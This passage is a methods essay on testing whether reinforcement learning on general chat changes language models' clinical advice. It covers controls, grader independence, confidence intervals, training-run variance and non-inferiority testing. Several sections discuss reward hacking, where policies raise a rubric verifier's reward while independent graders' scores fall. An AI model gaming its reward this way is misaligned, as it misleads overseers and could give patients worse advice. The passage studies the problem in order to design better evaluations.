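All these policies were trained on clinical tasks or dialogues. A search found no interactive clinical test of a policy trained only on general chat, so there is no direct evidence on whether such training makes a model better or worse at conducting a consultation.

The WildChat training described earlier may bring little benefit because it rewards one reply at a time. Suppose an immediate answer to Wendi earns 0.6 and a question about her pill earns 0.3, but her response would allow an answer worth 0.9. Training on single replies favours the immediate answer, while training on whole conversations can favour the question because the reward includes the later answer. A well-written rubric could also reward the question itself more highly, as some of HealthBench's do.

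Research on general tasks suggests that the problem isn't specific to medicine. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them over several turns. Performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task. The models' best attempts got only slightly worse, but their results became much less consistent. They often guessed at missing details, attempted a full solution too soon and then relied on it. A model that did this with Wendi would decide on an allergy and interpret her later answers to fit.

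*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley et al., 2025) shows that training without medical dialogue can improve this behaviour. The training method simulates how a conversation might continue after each possible reply and rewards the reply for its effect on the whole exchange. In a study with 201 people, the trained model raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. The tasks were ones such as writing documents, where users can judge the result, so the study doesn't show whether the model would ask a patient the right questions.

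### From simulated patients to real people

A few projects have tested their models with people as the patients. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) trained a model with simulated patients who revealed important information only after the model had built some rapport. Its score on 127 simulated cases nearly doubled, to 0.706. Clinicians then played the patients, and psychiatrists scored the conversations without knowing which model they were judging. *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another model that learned to question a simulated patient with a hidden medical profile, and Liévin and colleagues report that its developers also tested it with real patients.

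The best-known study of ordinary users tested existing chatbots instead of a new training method. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford (2025) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them to respond as if they were at home. Participants had to name a possible condition and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked.

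When the models received the scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Some users left out important details, and others didn't follow a correct suggestion from the model. The researchers assigned participants to groups at random, so differences between the participants are unlikely to explain the lack of benefit. But the participants were acting out written scenarios, and newer models may ask better questions than the three tested, which are now old.

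Bean and colleagues also had language models play the participants. These simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results did not predict where real people would fail.

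## How should a test of this transfer be designed?

Nobody appears to have measured whether training on general chat makes serious clinical failures more or less frequent. Such a test is feasible because WildChat and HealthBench are public, and the published experiments needed only short training runs on small open models.

### Write down the claim

Researchers should state the claim they want to test before they train anything, because the size of the test depends on it. About 1,000 conversations may be enough to show that the average clinical score rises. Researchers would need several times as many to show that serious failures do not become more frequent, and they would need a definition of serious failure that different clinicians would apply in the same way. The definition could cover any reply that receives a HealthBench penalty of 8 points or more, or that could delay emergency care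 if the patient followed it. Testing a claim about whole consultations would also require simulated patients, preferably from more than one simulator.

### Take the health prompts out

Everyday chat includes medical prompts, which could account for part of a small gain on a health test. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* filtered only 5% of its training data, but a WildChat study can filter all of its about 2,000 prompts.

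A language model can first screen the prompts for health content, with instructions to flag anything doubtful, such as a short story about a nurse or a request to translate a hospital letter. Two people can then read everything that remains, which takes each of them about 11 hours at 20 seconds per prompt. If the training set is too large for this, they can read a random sample, but a sample can miss health prompts. If they find none among 300, the true share could still be about 1%, or 1,000 prompts in a set of 100,000.

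The researchers should replace the removed health prompts with other chat prompts, so the amount of training stays the same, and also train a copy on the unfiltered set. The difference between the two trained models estimates what the health prompts contributed. Because the model learned some medicine before the experiment, the test can only show what further chat training does to a model that already has that knowledge.

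### Four models to compare with

The policy trained on filtered chat prompts needs four others beside it:

| Comparison model | Its training | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | None | Whether the medical answers changed at all |
| Compute-matched baseline | As many updates, on mathematics problems | Whether chat caused the change, or any reward-driven training would have |
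| Different reward | The same chat prompts, with a reward for spotting hazards, for example | Whether the result depends on what the reward asks for |
| Clinical prompts | As many updates, on medical conversations | How much of the possible gain chat training achieves |

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier work in which models improved substantially even when the reward was spurious. An improvement over the original model therefore doesn't prove that the chat reward taught the model anything useful. This is why the test should also include a model trained with a different reward, which serves the same purpose as OpenAI's generic-helpfulness control.

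Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) offer a partial example for the clinical prompts in *Health-SCORE*. They trained models on health conversations with a reward based on 29 reusable criteria, then tested them on HealthBench-Hard and on CSEDB, a Chinese dataset about safety and effectiveness, using rubrics that people had written for each case. Keeping the reward's criteria out of the test was sensible, but they had distilled those criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, which probably helped their models on HealthBench-Hard. A study of chat training should take its clinical criteria from elsewhere, or the comparison will make chat prompts look worse than they are.

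### Use graders that took no part in the training

Yang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the verifier and GPT-4.1 as the final grader in their WildChat experiments. Models from one family may share preferences, so a policy that learned to score well with the smaller model might also score well with the larger one without giving better advice. There is no evidence that this happened, but the design can't rule it out.

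Fan and Yoon found a wide gap between the verifier's scores and those of independent graders for models trained on HealthBench prompts. They trained Qwen3-8B once with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and once with GPT-5.4-mini. Three stronger models from different companies then graded replies to separate test prompts, and a criterion counted as met only if all three agreed that it was. The reward rose during training while the panel's scores fell. The grader should also come from a different family than the model that wrote the rubrics. Yang and colleagues used a DeepSeek model to write theirs, so a Claude or Gemini grader would have been more independent.

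Clinicians should then check a sample without knowing which policy wrote which reply. The test should report wrongly credited and wrongly rejected criteria separately, not just a single agreement figure, because one kind of error can do more harm than the other. The study of reward hacking compared graders with the majority of its panel and found that GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, wrongly credited 37.1% and wrongly rejected 1.0%, so a grader like it would overlook many omissions.

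Clinicians should review every reply that the grader flagged as a serious failure, to remove false alarms, and a random sample of the rest, to find failures that the grader missed. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) saves labelling effort by skipping prompts where both versions of a model give the same final answer, since labelling those can't reveal a difference. Two versions of a model rarely give identical medical advice, so this would save less effort here. Clinicians should also choose between some pairs of replies without seeing a rubric, to catch faults that the rubric doesn't mention.

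The test procedure should itself be tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same model. If the procedure finds a difference between them, it is faulty. Researchers could also check that the procedure detects a known change, by instructing a copy of the original policy to play down urgency. If it misses that change, its failure to find harm in the chat-trained policy is very weak evidence that there is none.

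### Report every penalty

The published results should include the score on each of the five axes and the average before clipping, even if it is negative. Bablani and colleagues already publish an unclipped score alongside the official one. A separate table should show how often each policy received each size of penalty.

A model can fail as often after training as before, but in different conversations. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) counts negative flips, which are answers that were right before an update and wrong after it. Suppose the original policy and the chat-trained policy each fail seriously in 20 of 1,000 conversations. If 15 of the chat-trained policy's failures are new, training fixed 15 conversations and broke 15 others, a negative flip rate of 15 in 980, or 1.5%. Clinicians would want to read the new failures, because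 they might be mostly missed emergencies, while the ones that training fixed were mostly minor drug interactions.

### How precise is a gain of two points?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, guidance from an Anthropic researcher, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. Another draw would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error measures how different it would typically be. When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends subtracting one score from the other for each question and working with the differences:

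SE = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average difference. Pairing usually narrows the interval because a conversation that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, and subtracting one model's score from the other's removes this shared difficulty.

Yang and colleagues don't report how much the differences vary between conversations, so the example below assumes a standard deviation of 25 points. With 1,000 conversations, the standard error is 25/√1,000, or 0.79, and the interval extends 1.55 points on either side. The last column shows the result without pairing, assuming each model's scores have a standard deviation of 30.

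| Change on HealthBench-Hard | Paired interval | Unpaired interval |
|---|---|---|
| +2.83 (7B, two-trial method) | 1.28 to 4.38 | 0.20 to 5.46 |
| +1.99 (Qwen3-4B, two-trial method) | 0.44 to 3.54 | −0.64 to 4.62 |
| −0.36 (7B, TICK) | −1.91 to 1.19 | −2.99 to 2.27 |

With pairing, both gains are distinguishable from zero. The measured loss is consistent with anything from a true loss of almost two points to a gain of about one. These conclusions depend on the assumed standard deviation of 25 points. If it were 35, the interval would extend 2.17 points on either side, and the gain of 1.99 points would no longer be distinguishable from zero.

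The formula also needs adapting to Yang and colleagues' average of five axis scores, which researchers can handle by resampling. They draw 1,000 conversations at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference between the two averages. They repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Researchers who collect five replies per conversation should not treat them as 5,000 independent results. Using a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller shows that ignoring such groups can make the standard error three times too small. Extra replies can still reduce the variance if the researchers first average them within each conversation. In one of Miller's examples, using two replies instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and using four reduces it by half. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library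 that does these paired and grouped calculations.

Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, would also make the scores steadier, but Miller advises against it because it changes the model's behaviour. In a medical test, it could hide the occasional bad reply that a patient might receive.

The same quantities show in advance what a test can detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points, the number of conversations must be at least

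n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

If s is 25, a test on 1,000 conversations can detect a difference of about 2.2 points. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 4,900 conversations, almost all of HealthBench. If only 100 of the conversations involve an emergency, the emergency score would have to change by about seven points for the test to detect it.

### One training run is not enough

These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test conversations. Training also involves chance. A number called the seed determines the order of the prompts and which replies the model writes during training, so a second run with another seed produces a different policy.

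How much scores differ when the same training is repeated varies a great deal between studies, none of which tested medical advice. *QLPO* (2026) repeated GRPO training three times and reports a standard deviation of 0.7 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trained a model to operate computer screens, the best and worst of three runs were less than a point apart. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained one configuration three times; two runs scored about 76 and the other scored 68.7, a range of 7.7 points.

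*What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that a two-point gain from a single run of reward-driven training is not defensible. The example supports this, even with the modest 0.7 from *QLPO*. Including it raises the standard error to √(0.79² + 0.7²), or 1.06, and widens the interval to 2.07 points either side. The interval for the gain of 2.83 is still above zero, at 0.76 to 4.90, but the interval for the gain of 1.99 now includes zero, at −0.08 to 4.06.

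When both policies come from single training runs, chance affects both. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, requires a difference of at least 2.77 times the standard deviation between runs, which would be 1.9 points here. The two-trial method of Yang and colleagues beat the next-best reward by 0.62, 0.18 and 0.27 points on its three models. Each lead is well below 1.9 points, so none means much on its own. Coming first on all three models is better evidence. If the five rewards were equally good and the three results independent, a particular reward would do so by luck only once in 125 times.

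Five runs per reward would reduce the part of the standard error that comes from training from 0.7 to 0.31. Each run should draw a new set of 2,000 prompts, because the claim is about general chat rather than one particular set. *WinDOM* also varied its training examples between runs. Researchers should report the worst run as well, because a developer releases one policy and it could be the one that collapsed.

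### Too many comparisons

Testing all 75 of Yang and colleagues' axis scores at the usual 5% threshold would produce about four false positives even if training had no effect. For a single policy scored on five independent axes, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. The plan should therefore name one main comparison in advance and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the others.

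Choosing among saved versions of a model causes the same problem. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated 100 candidate models that were all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. When any candidate that passed an ordinary test at the 5% significance level could replace the old model, one did so in 97.5% of trials. Correcting for the 100 attempts reduced this to 3.0%. A WildChat study can avoid the problem by choosing its final version using the 4,000 HealthBench conversations outside the hard set, and then testing that version once on the hard set.

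### How to show that a policy is not worse

Finding no significant loss does not show that the policy is safe, because a small or noisy test rarely finds anything significant. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the new model is 0.20 worse, the largest acceptable loss is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that approves the model unless the test detects harm would approve it 56% of the time.

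A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the new model is not worse by more than a set margin, the largest loss the researchers would accept. The model passes only if the whole confidence interval lies above that loss. In the same example, the harmful model passes less than 0.1% of the time. For the loss of 0.36 points, the paired interval extends down to −1.91, so the policy would pass with a margin of two points and fail with a margin of one. When the interval includes variation between training runs, it extends to −2.43 and the policy fails at both margins.

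The policy should also pass separately for important groups of conversations, such as emergencies, pregnancy and medication. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that was slightly too harmful in one of 32 groups. It passed the test for significant harm in 99.7% of trials and the non-inferiority test in 2.6%. Correcting for multiple comparisons makes the test for significant harm more lenient, because harm becomes harder to detect. The non-inferiority test needs no such correction when every group has to pass, but that requirement makes a good model more likely to fail in at least one group by chance.

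The choice of margin matters as much as the data. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of two points when comparing accuracy, recommends a smaller one where a wrong action would do serious harm, and notes that regulators require trials to fix the margin beforehand. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) adds that the margin should be based on knowledge of the field, which for medical advice suggests that clinicians and patients should set it. The team that built the reward shouldn't, because a generous margin makes its own policy more likely to pass. A margin in HealthBench points is hard for patients to interpret, so it would be better to ask how many additional missed emergencies per 10,000 conversations would be acceptable, and in return for what benefit.

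### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a policy has no serious failures in 1,000 conversations. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^1,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The policy could therefore still have a true failure rate of about three per 1,000 conversations. If only 100 of the conversations were emergencies, its failure rate in emergencies could be about 3%.

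Small failure rates also add up over several replies. A policy that fails in 2% of replies has a roughly 10% chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of failing at least once in five replies if the failures are independent, which they probably aren't. The same 2% could come from a tenth of conversations in which the policy fails 20% of the time. Patients in that tenth would have a 67% chance of at least one failure in five replies, while other patients would see no failures. Collecting several replies to each conversation would show which is the case.

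Comparing two small rates is even harder. If failures doubled from 10 to 20 in 1,000 conversations, and no conversation failed under both policies, the increase of 10 would have a margin of error of about 11, so an ordinary test could miss it.

A non-inferiority test has the same difficulty. If the original policy fails in 20 conversations and the chat-trained policy fails in 20 different ones, the observed difference is zero, but the interval extends 1.2 percentage points on either side, so the result can't rule out an additional 12 failures per 1,000. If the acceptable increase is half a percentage point, the test would need about 12,600 conversations to give a policy that is truly no worse an 80% chance of passing.

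No public health test with physician-written rubrics for each conversation is that large. Researchers can learn more from fewer conversations by choosing cases where failures are likely, such as emergencies that look mild. The failure rate on those cases wouldn't represent the rate in everyday use, but an increase after chat training would be much easier to detect.

### Testing again after an update

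Developers of commercial assistants change their rewards and training data repeatedly, so a single test soon goes out of date. Zhang and colleagues' procedure is meant for model upgrades in general, but it would suit a clinical assistant. The developer keeps the old model, chooses one candidate using development data, and compares the two models on conversations not used to choose the candidate. If the candidate fails, the old model stays in service. A repaired candidate needs to be tested on new conversations, because the developer has now learned from the old ones.

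Small permitted losses also accumulate. If the margin is one point and the test is precise enough, ten updates that each lose 0.9 points would all pass and leave the model nine points worse. Testers should therefore compare each new version with a fixed early version as well as with its predecessor.

The approach needs many test examples. In a small experiment on recognising handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues found that every candidate failed, including some with better average accuracy, because each digit had only 35 to 37 test examples. The rest of their evidence comes from simulations, and they say it doesn't show that language models can pass with a realistic amount of testing. A developer who adopts this standard without enough clinical conversations to test on will reject good updates along with bad ones.

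### What each result would justify

| Result | What it would justify saying | What it would not justify saying |
|---|---|---|
| The average rises over the original policy in repeated runs | This training raised the average score on such conversations | Chat prompts caused the rise, or serious failures became rarer |
| The average also beats the compute-matched baseline | Chat training did more than the same amount of other training | Larger models or other chat rewards would gain too |
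| The gain disappears without the health prompts | Health prompts produced most of it | Chat about other subjects can never help |
| Serious failures show no significant increase | The test did not detect harm | The policy is no more dangerous than before |
| Serious failures pass a non-inferiority test | Any increase is probably smaller than the margin | The policy is safe for patients |
| No serious failures in 1,000 conversations | The rate is probably below 0.3% on similar conversations | The policy never fails, or is equally reliable in emergencies |
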